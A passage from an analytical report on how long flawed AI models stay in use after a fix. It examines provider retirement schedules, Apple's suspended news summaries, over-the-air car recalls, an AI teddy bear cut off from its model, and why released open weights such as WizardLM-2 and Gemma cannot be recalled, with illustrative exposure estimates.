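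Retirement dates for other models also vary by provider. Microsoft's June schedule retires GPT-4.1 for commercial customers on 14 October 2026. OpenAI retires it on 14 January 2027, and Microsoft keeps it in its US government cloud until 14 October 2027. Core42's *Model Deprecations and Retirements* lists OpenAI's o1 until 19 November 2026, almost four weeks after OpenAI's own date. A model may therefore still be running elsewhere after its developer announces that it has been retired.

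### How long one flaw could last

Suppose a developer finds a flaw today in a base model that it launched six months ago, and already has a corrected version. The developer follows OpenAI's notice rules and gives the minimum notice. A reseller follows Microsoft's rules and also hosts the fine-tunes. A quarter of the model's one million daily uses come from customers outside the developer's app, through a pinned version, the reseller or a fine-tune. None of these customers moves off the flawed model before the deadline. All the numbers are invented except those in the notice rules.

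| Route | Share of use | Longest time under ordinary rules | Uses of the flawed version | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 60% | About a day | 0.3 million | Hours |
| Alias | 15% | About a day, if the developer moves it at once | 0.1 million | Hours |
| Pinned version | 10% | Six months | 18 million | Hours |
| Reseller | 10% | 12 months, the rest of the model's 18 | 37 million | Hours, once the reseller agrees |
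| Fine-tune at the reseller | 5% | 24 months, a year longer than its base | 37 million | Hours, if the reseller includes fine-tunes |

Three quarters of the model's use moves to the corrected version within a day. The remaining exposure totals about 92 million uses, and less than half a percent of it comes from that three quarters. The fine-tunes have the smallest share of daily use but produce about two fifths of the exposure because they stay in use so long.

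The last column shows what the host could achieve, but its policy doesn't guarantee this because the exceptions set no deadline. If every host cut off the model in about five hours, as in the suspension of Fable 5, users would make roughly 200,000 more requests to the flawed version. But a quarter of the model's use would stop without warning, which might include a hospital's appointment line or a bank's fraud checks.

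Fine-tunes are also the easiest to overlook in an emergency. OpenAI's fine-tunes share their base model's retirement schedule, so retiring the base model early should end them too. Microsoft gives fine-tunes their own schedule, and its emergency clause covers "a model" with security or compliance issues without specifying whether that includes the model's fine-tunes. Microsoft hosts the fine-tunes, so it could switch them off, but someone would have to decide that the flaw had carried over, perhaps after testing many customers' models one by one.

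A developer could also choose a notice period between five hours and two years. If it persuaded the reseller to join it in giving everyone 30 days, the flawed version would get about 8 million more uses, less than a tenth of the total under the ordinary rules. If one use in every 100,000 injured someone, as in the first section's example, the ordinary rules would lead to about 900 injuries, a month's notice to about 80, and an immediate shutdown to two. A month would give careful customers time to test a replacement, but Kim's study suggests that many others would still be using the old version when it was shut down.

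## AI features inside phones, cars and toys

Microsoft can switch off a customer's fine-tuned model because it runs the servers. A company that has sold a phone with a model inside it has less control, because the phone belongs to someone else and may go unused for weeks. The owner usually has to install an update before the company can patch or withdraw the model.

### Three ways to stop a feature

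A manufacturer can stop an AI feature with a server switch, a device update or a physical recall. Which of these works depends largely on where the model runs.

The model behind many AI toys runs on a server, not in the toy. The toy records a child's question, sends it to the model over the internet and plays back the answer. The company can block these requests or send them to a different model, which changes every online toy at once without the owner doing anything. Google used this kind of server switch when it paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people.

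When a phone runs its own model, the manufacturer cannot disable a feature by blocking requests to a server. It can still switch the feature off remotely if it has designed the phone's software in advance to check a setting on the company's servers before using the feature. The manufacturer must also decide whether the feature should work when the phone is offline. If it does, the switch will not reach offline phones, but disabling it offline may remove the feature's main attraction.

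Without such a check, the manufacturer has to issue a device update, which can replace the software, the weights or both. Each device has to download the update, and the owner often has to approve it and wait for a restart. In a physical recall, owners take the product to a workshop, send it back or throw it away. This is the slowest method, but it may be the only one if the hardware is at fault or the product can't receive updates.

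| Method | If the device calls a hosted model | If the model runs on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Server switch | Works at once on every device | Works only if the software checks the server and the device is online |
| Device update | Needed only for faults in the device's own software | The usual method |
| Physical recall | Needed for faulty hardware | Needed for faulty hardware, or if the device can't receive updates |

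### Apple's news summaries

On 28 October 2024 Apple released iOS 18.1, a version of the iPhone's operating system, according to its *About the security content of iOS 18.1 and iPadOS 18.1* (2024). It gave Apple's latest iPhones a feature that condenses several notifications into one sentence. As Willison (2024) understood it in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, a small Apple model wrote the summaries on the phone itself. Summaries of news alerts appeared beside the publisher's logo, so readers could easily take them for the publisher's own words.

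By 14 December the BBC had complained to Apple about a summary of its news that falsely reported that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Another summary misreported a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister as news of his arrest. Silicon UK's *Apple Suspends AI-Generated News Notifications After Errors* lists two more, including one that announced the winner of the world darts championship hours before the event.

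The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond to the BBC until January, when it promised an update to label summaries written by AI. Reporters Without Borders and Britain's National Union of Journalists wanted the feature removed because a label would not correct false headlines. Apple said it had no plans to suspend the summaries but did so about a week later.

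| Date | Event | Days since the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 14 December 2024, at the latest | The BBC complains | 0 |
| Early January 2025 | Apple promises clearer labels | About three weeks |
| 16 January | Apple disables news summaries in a test release of iOS 18.3 | 33 |
| 27 January | Apple releases iOS 18.3 to the public | 44 |
| 22 July | News summaries return in a test release of iOS 26 | 220 |
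| September | Apple releases iOS 26 to the public | About nine months |

The change of 16 January reached only developers and volunteer beta testers. Everyone else had to wait for the public release on 27 January, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.3 and iPadOS 18.3* (2025).

iOS 18.3 turned summaries off for apps in Apple's "News & Entertainment" category, and 9to5Mac found such apps marked "Temporarily Unavailable" in the phone's settings. Summaries of messages and other notifications continued. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* reports that these now appeared in italics, that the settings warned of possible errors, and that owners could turn summaries off for a single app from the lock screen. Apple therefore used the same update to withdraw the feature where errors did most damage and to label it elsewhere.

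A phone that stayed on iOS 18.1 or 18.2 presumably went on summarising the news, because Apple tied the suspension to the new version and did not mention a server switch. Owners could turn off the summaries themselves, but those who hadn't heard about the problem had no reason to. Similarly, Smith (2025) writes in *Considerations for New iOS Versions* that when a developer stops supporting an old version of iOS, people who already have the app carry on "as though nothing happened".

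Apple restored news summaries in the fourth test release of iOS 26, which developers received on 22 July, according to AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26*. After installing it, users chose which kinds of app to summarise. Only the news category carried a warning, shown in red letters, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Users could also report a bad summary. The public version of iOS 26 kept the feature, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*.

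Reporters Without Borders had asked Apple to keep the summaries off until there was no risk of an inaccurate headline. Apple concedes in its red warning that the risk remains. It may well have improved the model in the intervening months, but the visible change was that readers now had to opt in, knowing the feature could mislead them. This does little to help a publisher whose logo appears next to a false summary.

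### How long phones kept the old version

Nobody seems to have published figures for how quickly owners installed iOS 18.3. TelemetryDeck, a company that collects usage statistics from apps, has measured similar releases:

- iOS 17.3 came out in January 2024. On 1 March it was on about 63% of devices, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS versions market share in March 2024* (2024), while all versions of iOS 17 together were on 81%.
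- iOS 18.6 came out in late July 2025. It passed 70% in the first half of September, according to TelemetryDeck's *iOS Minor Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026), when all versions of iOS 18 together were on about 87%.

The comparison with all versions of iOS 17 or 18 matters because a phone still on iOS 17 in January 2025 had never had the summaries, so it had nothing to correct. In both cases, after about six weeks, roughly four fifths of the devices on the current generation of iOS had the newest release.

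Suppose iOS 18.3 spread at the same rate, with a steady fraction of the remaining owners updating each day. The share of phones still on an older version t days after the release is then

5^(−t/42),

which halves about every 18 days. Half the phones would have had the update by mid-February and four fifths by 10 March. The remaining exposure after the release is therefore 42/ln 5 ≈ 26 more days of use by everyone, a little worse than the 20 days in the first section's invented example.

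Apple has not said how many news summaries its phones produced. If it was a million a day, the exposure looks like this:

| Period | Length | News summaries from the flawed version |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to decision | 33 days | 33 million |
| Decision to public release | 11 days | 11 million |
| After the release | Equivalent to 26 full days | 26 million |
| For comparison, a server switch that takes effect evenly over 24 hours | Equivalent to half a day | 0.5 million |

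After Apple decided to disable news summaries, its phones would have produced 37 million more of them, over 70 times as many as if Apple had been able to switch them off from a server. But Apple took almost as long to make the decision as the decision then took to take effect. Disabling the summaries a week after the BBC complained would have prevented about 26 million of them, as many as if every owner had installed iOS 18.3 on the day it was released.

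These figures could be too high or too low. Only the latest iPhones could produce the summaries, and people with newer phones tend to update sooner. MacRumors' *iOS 18 Installed on 76% of iPhones Introduced in the Last Four* (2025) reported Apple's figures from that January, which put iOS 18 on 76% of iPhones from the previous four years but only 68% of all iPhones. But Smith notes that uptake jumps when Apple turns on automatic updates, so more phones may have kept the old version in the first weeks than a smooth curve implies. TelemetryDeck's data also come mostly from American and European apps by small developers, and include iPads.

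### Recalls that arrive over the air

Carmakers also update their vehicles' software over the internet, or "over the air". In the United States, they must treat a safety defect in software as a recall, even if no car visits a workshop, and report the number of repaired vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator. Public figures on how many devices have received a fix are therefore much better for cars than for phones.

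Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, recalled 24,214 of its 2025 models because of a fault in Highway Assist, which can steer, brake and accelerate on motorways while the driver supervises. On 14 May 2025 the software misclassified what was in front of a car in stop-and-go traffic. The driver didn't brake either, and the car hit the vehicle ahead at 6 mph, injuring nobody. Rivian's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585* (2025), filed with NHTSA, gives the chronology, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) gives the later counts.

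| Date | Event | Vehicles without the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2025 | The crash | 24,214 |
| 19 May | Rivian opens an investigation | 24,214 |
| 3 June | Rivian releases the corrected software | 24,214 |
| 29 August | Rivian decides to call the correction a safety recall | Not reported |
| 8 September | Rivian files its report | Under 1%, so at most 242 |
| 17 October | Rivian begins notifying owners | Not reported |
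| 21 January 2026 | First quarterly report | 107 |
| 23 April | Second quarterly report | 65 |
| 29 July | Third quarterly report | 64 |

Rivian had a correction ready 20 days after the crash. It may have started work on the correction before the crash, because its factory began installing the new software in cars on 13 May, the day before. The update then reached 99% of the vehicles within 97 days. If the same fraction of the remaining owners installed it each day, the number of uncorrected cars halved every 15 days or less, slightly faster than the estimate for iPhones.

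The legal recall came long after most of the repairs, and the first letters to owners went out 136 days after the update. Owners had to install the update themselves, which took about an hour according to Rivian's letter, *Important Safety Recall*. Before the letter arrived, an owner who kept postponing the installation might not have realised that it contained a safety repair. The letters probably helped with the last few cars, but they may mainly show how little a letter can do at that stage. Between April and July 2026, one more owner out of 65 installed the update.

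If people drive those 64 cars as much as the others, they do about as much driving with the flawed software in a year as the whole recalled fleet did in one day. That is a good result for a fault that had caused one slow collision, but it would be less reassuring if the brakes could fail. Volvo later recalled some of its hybrid and electric cars because they could lose all braking while going downhill. NHTSA urged owners to install the update immediately, and Volvo told them not to drive until they had done so. The repair was ready to download, but each car remained dangerous until its owner saw the warning and acted on it.

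### When the manufacturer keeps the cars

Waymo owns its fleet of driverless taxis, so it doesn't need to persuade car owners to accept a fix. In 2025, some of its taxis stopped for school buses but drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo traced this to software it had deployed widely in mid-September. This software predicted other road users' behaviour differently, and sometimes classified the taxi as blocking the bus and needing to move.

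NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, dates the first known case to 22 September. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. If the installations were evenly spread, the average vehicle went uncorrected for 12 days after the decision, six before installation began and six during it. The 38 days between the first case and the decision were about three times as long.

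But the update may not have fixed the whole problem. Austin's school district counted 19 cases in which a Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo offered reassurance about its software updates. Some of those five taxis may still have been waiting for the correction. School officials reported at least three incidents after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025), and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining two from January 2026. A delayed update can't explain these later cases, which may have a different cause. The number of installed updates shows only how far a correction has spread, so somebody still has to check that the cars now stop for buses.

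As a faster measure, the school district had asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the roads when children travel to and from school. This would have been the kind of limit on use that O'Brien and colleagues describe. It requires no new software or diagnosis, and it would have covered the riskiest hours while Waymo's engineers looked for the cause.

Repeat repairs are fairly common. AutoSoftToday's *Q1 2026 Recall Roundup* (2026) counted 39 vehicle software recalls in the United States that quarter, five of which dealt with defects that an earlier repair had failed to fix. Only 15 of the 39 recalls allowed over-the-air updates, but these covered 82% of the roughly seven million vehicles recalled.

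When a car can't be fixed over the internet, its owner has to visit a dealer, and many don't. Rivian recalled 17,260 vehicles whose headlights could fail in cold weather, which required a new part. The recall was 65% complete according to *Headlight low beams may fail/fmvss 108* (2025), a summary of NHTSA's data, which leaves about 6,000 cars unrepaired. Some software recalls are no faster. Audi recalled 1,620 cars in March 2026 because a software error could turn off their lane departure warning. *Lane departure warning deactivated* (2026) gives a completion rate of 16%, though only weeks had passed. The headlight recall didn't involve AI, but a car with a flawed driving model and no internet connection would also have to go to a dealer.

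### The teddy bear that lost its model

A toy that calls a hosted model is, in principle, much easier to correct. Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, has a microphone and speaker and gets its answers from a model on the internet. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on 13 November 2025 that Kumma would discuss sexual fetishes at length and tell a child where to find knives and pills. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* describes the findings.

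OpenAI supplied the bear's default model, GPT-4o. On 14 November, one day after the report, OpenAI confirmed it had cut off FoloToy's access, according to Futurism. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended the company for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) also reports. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys and announced a safety audit.

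FoloToy's decision to stop sales did not affect bears it had already sold. OpenAI's suspension could, because each answer from its model required a new request to its servers. But the suspension could not stop all the bad answers, because customers could choose the bear's model on a website, and one option came from the French company Mistral. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the conversations about fetishes came from GPT-4o, while the advice about knives, pills and matches came in tests with Mistral's model. A supplier can withdraw only its own model, and the toy maker can then switch to another supplier just as quickly.

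FoloToy resumed sales on Monday 24 November, ten days after OpenAI confirmed the suspension. It said it had spent a full week on review and testing, and had added stronger safety rules through its cloud system. Bears already sold could therefore get the new rules without their owners installing anything. FoloToy described the pause in sales as voluntary and said it had acted as soon as it learned of the problem.

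It's unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices on FoloToy's website. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back on the Market* reported that the site still advertised GPT-4o. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, a report by the news agency AFP, said the site named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Some of this may have been old advertising copy. The GPT-5.1 options suggest that OpenAI had lifted its suspension, although FoloToy might also have obtained the models through a reseller. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy answered when Futurism asked.

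OpenAI acted quickly once the report was public, but PIRG's researchers had found the fault, by buying the toy and talking to it. R.J. Cross, who helped write the report, called the withdrawal of one product "far from a systemic fix" in CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), since shops still sold plenty of other AI toys. The size of the customer may also affect how quickly OpenAI acts. FoloToy was a small customer, and suspending it cost OpenAI little. OpenAI also has a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toymakers, and might hesitate longer before cutting off millions of Mattel's toys just before Christmas.

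### Devices that no longer get updates

Some iPhone owners never install the update, and after some years others no longer can, although the curve for iPhones falls towards zero, which implies that everyone eventually installs it. Manufacturers stop writing new software for old devices because each additional model needs its own testing and newer software may need more memory or a faster processor than they have.

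iOS Ref's *iOS usage* (2024) lists the last version of iOS that each older iPhone can run. The iPhone 8 and iPhone X, both from 2017, stop at iOS 16, and the iPhone 6 stops at iOS 12. In October 2024 about 11% of iPhone use still came from iOS 15 or older, at least three generations behind. Apple's count for February 2026 was similar. It found 24% of iPhones on iOS 18, one generation behind, and 10% on something older, according to iClarified's *iOS 26 Adoption Reaches 74% on Recent iPhones, 66% Overall [Chart]* (2026). By the end of October, iOS 18 was down to 6.6% of the devices in TelemetryDeck's *iOS Versions Market Share in 2026* (2026).

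These old phones did not affect the correction of Apple's news summaries because they could not run the feature, and every phone that could run it was recent enough for iOS 18.3. But Apple will eventually stop updating the phones it sold with a built-in model in 2024. If someone discovers a serious flaw in that model after the last update, Apple would have to prepare a special release for hardware it no longer supports and get it to owners who may have ignored updates for years.

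If 5% of the phones in the iOS 18.3 example never got the correction, after 17 months they would have produced as many summaries with the flawed version as all the phones that were just slow to update. The true total would probably be lower, because people use old phones less and eventually throw them away, but the manufacturer can't speed this up.

If FoloToy went out of business and turned off its servers, its bears would stop talking, and any danger from the model would end. A toy that runs the model on its own hardware would keep talking as long as someone charged it, with no company left to correct the model.

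## Why released weights cannot be recalled

An open-weight model, like a toy that runs its own model, can stay in use after its developer stops supporting it, and it is much easier to copy than a toy. Under a 2023 presidential order, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the risks of releasing weights. It concluded that developers who release them "cannot rescind access to the weights" or moderate how people use them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A website can take a model down, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on.

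### From download to product

Many people get open weights from Hugging Face, a website with more than three million public models. A developer uploads the files to its own page there, where it can later replace or delete them and see how often people download them. Once someone has downloaded the files, the developer cannot see whether anyone runs them, or for what purpose.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of copies of a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including automated software tests that fetch the same model repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once and runs it on thousands of servers may count as a single download.

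The figures for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, show how uncertain the totals are. Lambert and Brand counted 942 million downloads up to March 2026, while Alibaba reported more than 3 billion in six months (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Alibaba also claimed over 300,000 derivatives, but Hugging Face counted 151,448 that August, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, in a report quoted by Constellation Research. Consistent with that pace, the total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *Hugging Face报告*). Alibaba may be including copies on other sites, but it would have no agreed list to start from if it wanted to warn everyone who had built on Qwen.

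The simplest kind of copy is a mirror, an identical set of files on another page or site. A developer can find mirrors by searching for the model's name, but only the uploader or the host can remove them. Some models have no central page to remove. NTIA cites Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another.

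Other people make compressed copies of released models, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Going from the usual 16 bits per weight to 8 cuts a model with 141 billion weights from 282 gigabytes to 141. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found 28,531 Qwen copies in GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team had published 54 of them, so it could delete less than 0.2% itself.

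Derivatives can also behave differently from the original. Besides fine-tunes, they include adapters and merged models. An adapter is a small file of changes that software applies to the base model when it loads both, and a merged model combines the weights of two or more models. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counted 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 compressed copies and 14,455 merged models on 3 February 2026. Researchers usually trace a derivative through a tag in which its uploader names the parent model. If the uploader leaves out the tag, or a company keeps its fine-tune private, the original developer may never learn that the derivative exists.

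Even the public derivatives of a model include many that people made from other derivatives rather than from the original. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1. People had made only 18 of them from IBM's own files and the other 128 from earlier derivatives. However, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models two or more steps from the original received only 7% of downloads.

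Finally, somebody puts the model into a product, such as a phone app or a company's help desk. The product's owner can replace the model, but the model's developer usually cannot, and may not know that the product uses it. According to NTIA, large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal request to take them down is more likely to work, while a small model on a laptop is much harder to find.

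### What a developer can do about a flaw

A developer that discovers a flaw after release still has several options.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official page | People who have not yet downloaded the model, and software that fetches it from that page | Mirrors, saved copies and derivatives |
| Publish a corrected version | People who choose to switch, and software that fetches the newest files | Saved copies and models derived from the old weights |
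| Warn users | People who follow the developer's announcements | Users who do not know which model is inside their product |
| Change or revoke the licence | Companies that worry about lawsuits | People who ignore licences, and copies whose licence is irrevocable |
| Ask hosts to remove copies | Public mirrors and hosted services that the developer can find | Renamed, private and BitTorrent copies |

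A developer can update some users' copies of a model by replacing the files on its official page. Many programs request a model from Hugging Face by name when they start. If the developer puts corrected weights under that name, these programs can load them at the next start without any action by their owners, much as an API customer using an alias gets a new version. Programs that are pinned to the old version or use a saved copy keep the flaw. If the developer deletes the page, programs that depend on it may stop working, but their owners can get them running again by pointing them to a mirror.

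A developer's warnings can cover a large share of use if it knows whom to contact. Half of all downloads from Hugging Face go to 200 models, according to Hugging Face (2026), so a developer could focus on the publishers of its most popular derivatives and ignore thousands that hardly anyone uses. People who had already downloaded the popular derivatives would not get the warning unless the publishers could pass it on.

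A licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to find out who is breaking it and then go to court, possibly abroad. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Many developers have also given up the power to revoke a licence. The popular Apache 2.0 licence grants perpetual, irrevocable copyright permission, so a developer can put later versions under stricter terms but cannot withdraw permission for copies it has already released.

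Withdrawing or patching a released model does not delete the copies on other people's computers, and the software that runs those copies doesn't need to connect to the developer's servers. Unless the developer built some protection into the model before release, the old copies will work exactly as before.

### WizardLM-2

Microsoft found in April 2024 that it could not recall released weights. On 15 April, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2 8x22B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, along with smaller versions. Microsoft deleted the models from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. The team apologised on X on 16 April, saying it was unfamiliar with the new release process and had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar text, according to Android Authority. Microsoft required its Deployment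 Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarised reporting by The Information.

A few hours were enough time to copy the model. At 16 bits per weight, the largest version takes up about 282 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can download in under 40 minutes. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had copied the model and put the files back on GitHub and Hugging Face. The upload history of one such copy, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, begins on 16 April, the day of the apology.

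Other Hugging Face users then made copies of alpindale's version. One of them, FuturisticVibes, compressed it to 8 bits per weight and published the result as *WizardLM-2-8x22B 8.0bpw h8 EXL2*. Microsoft had never published this file, so deleting its own pages could not affect it.

Commercial hosts kept the model available too. OctoAI, a hosting company for open models, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI left it in service under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", because it planned to keep replacing the model behind that name with better fine-tunes. A search for "WizardLM" among hosted model names would have missed it. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to companies that run models, used the original name. In October 2026, two and a half years after the withdrawal, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the model under Microsoft's name,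 at $0.62 per million tokens.

OctoAI also arranged the test that Microsoft had missed. The testing company Vijil gave WizardLM-2 98.33 out of 100 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89.46 for the base model. WizardLM-2 failed two of 50 deliberate attack prompts and the base model failed none, but that difference is too small to conclude much. Neither company was disinterested, since OctoAI wanted customers for the model and Vijil wanted customers for its tests. Still, their results suggest that the failed withdrawal did little harm. Microsoft did not have these results when it deleted the model, and the copies would have spread just as fast if the test had gone badly.

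The team said on 16 April that it was completing the test quickly, but there seems to be no public record of Microsoft releasing the model again. There is also no sign that Microsoft asked anyone to remove the copies, and it declined to comment to 404 Media. Its researchers had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which would have made such a request awkward. The case therefore shows that deleting the official page achieves little, but not what a determined effort to remove the copies might have achieved. WizardLM-2 8x22B is too large for most home computers, so requests to Hugging Face and a few hosting companies might have ended much of its use, even if private copies remained.

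### Gemma

Google's withdrawal of Gemma, a family of smaller open-weight models, was much narrower. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her and provided links to fake news articles. According to VentureBeat, Google announced on 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers can try its models.

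Google said it removed Gemma from AI Studio to prevent confusion, because non-developers had been using it there to ask factual questions. It told Fortune (2025) that Gemma was not meant for consumers or for factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through an API, and anyone could still download the weights.

In a second letter on 21 November, Blackburn objected that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the hundreds of applications into which developers had already built the same weights (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma, though this is probably the number of downloads, many of them automatic. By her account, Google had replied that all language models sometimes make things up and that removing Gemma from AI Studio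 was enough to reduce the risk.

Google closed the easiest route to Gemma for people without technical skills, who were perhaps the most likely to mistake an invented allegation for a fact. But an app built on Gemma could go on repeating the allegation to its own users, and Google could not add a filter to the app. Blackburn pointed out that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent allegations when asked the same question. Google hosts Gemini, so Google could patch it centrally if it did start to defame her. When Blackburn told Google to shut its models down until it could control them, Google could have done so for Gemini but not for the downloaded copies of Gemma.

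Google did not try to withdraw the weights. It has since released Gemma 4, which people can try in AI Studio (Google, *Gemma 4*), and it still offers earlier versions for download. By the time Gemma 4 came out, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*. Google also switched to the Apache 2.0 license for Gemma 4, which makes the model easier for companies to adopt but leaves Google with less legal power over it if someone finds a serious flaw.

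### How a flaw passes to derivatives

The copies of WizardLM-2 and Gemma that people had downloaded kept whatever faults the originals had. Derivatives can inherit those faults too, in ways that depend on how people made them. A fine-tune, like the hosted ones described earlier, adds changes to the base model's weights w. A compressed copy is w with each number rounded. A simple merge of two models is a weighted average,

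a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first model's share.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights is meant to preserve its behaviour, so a compressed copy will usually keep a flaw. Merging the model with another could weaken the flaw, leave it intact or combine it with one from the other model. To incorporate a fix, the maker of any derivative has to redo it from the corrected weights, and anyone who built on that derivative then has to rebuild from the new version.

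Fine-tuning can also remove the base model's protections. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage. According to *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), an organisation that reuses somebody else's fine-tune must decide whether to deploy, block or patch the model, often without a full account of how the supplier trained it.

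The best recent measurement of how flawed models spread concerns a fault in the files, not in what the models learned. Some weights are stored in a format called pickle, which can also contain program code, and this code can run as soon as someone opens the file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, began with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged for this or similar dangers. They then searched public code for the models' names and looked for other models derived from them.

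More than a fifth of the flagged models appeared in the code of at least one software project, and together they appeared in over 21,000 places across more than 5,000 projects. Nguyen and colleagues also found 419 fine-tunes, 185 software packages and over 1,200 applications on Hugging Face that used them. One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had 655,000 downloads. People had made 24 fine-tunes of it, some in the same unsafe format, and had built it into 82 applications.

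The study suggests that a lot of use continues after a public warning. However, a model's name in a project's code does not prove that anyone runs the model, and many public projects are abandoned. Some developers may also have added a model before the database flagged it. Nguyen and colleagues found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they analysed, that developers checked where a model had come from or cleaned its files before loading them.

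A flaw in a model's behaviour could be harder to remove than malicious code in a model file. Someone who fine-tunes a model from an unsafe file can get rid of the code by saving the result in a safer format, but a learned tendency to give dangerous advice stays in the weights whatever the format. A scanner can look for suspicious code in a file, but finding bad advice requires running the model and asking questions that prompt it.

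How far a flaw spreads depends on which model has it. The 16,977 flagged models had only 419 known fine-tunes between them, probably because most were obscure. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) found that, among 109,211 models, 161 base models had 98,436 descendants, about 90% of the total. A flaw in one of those 161 could reach hundreds or thousands of other models, although the makers of those descendants could all watch the same source for warnings.

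### How quickly people stop using old models

Once people outside the developer's control have copies of a model's weights, the developer can never again be sure that nobody can run the model. People can still choose to stop running an old model, and many do.

Llama provides the clearest evidence that users can leave a model quickly when they have attractive alternatives. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the text that went through the leading open models on OpenRouter, according to Lambert and Brand. By August their share was zero, although the data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so some customers may still have been using Meta's. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most users, often by changing a name in their software.

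People who build new models moved away from Meta more slowly. Its share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026. Downloads held up even better. Lambert and Brand put Llama's total at 323.7 million in September 2025 and 476 million in March 2026, so about a third of all Llama downloads came in those six months, after Meta had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Many of these downloads were probably automatic, and some of those come from software that still depends on an old model.

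Some kinds of model stay in use much longer than others. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in summer 2026 came from that year, while 13 dated from 2022. Software downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in seven months. It turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can search by meaning. Programs cannot usefully compare lists from two different models, so a company that replaces the model has to process all its stored documents again. Models that write text seem to be replaced faster. Özcan and colleagues found that in July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old.

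Nobody seems to have measured how quickly use falls after a developer announces a flaw in an open-weight model, as opposed to releasing a better one. As a rough illustration, suppose that a model has a million uses a day and that its use halves every six months. The remaining exposure is then

182/ln 2 ≈ 263 days of full use,

or 263 million uses. This is about 13 times the first section's figure for a device. A developer could shorten the wait by making the corrected version better or cheaper to run, since most users have little reason to keep a worse model.

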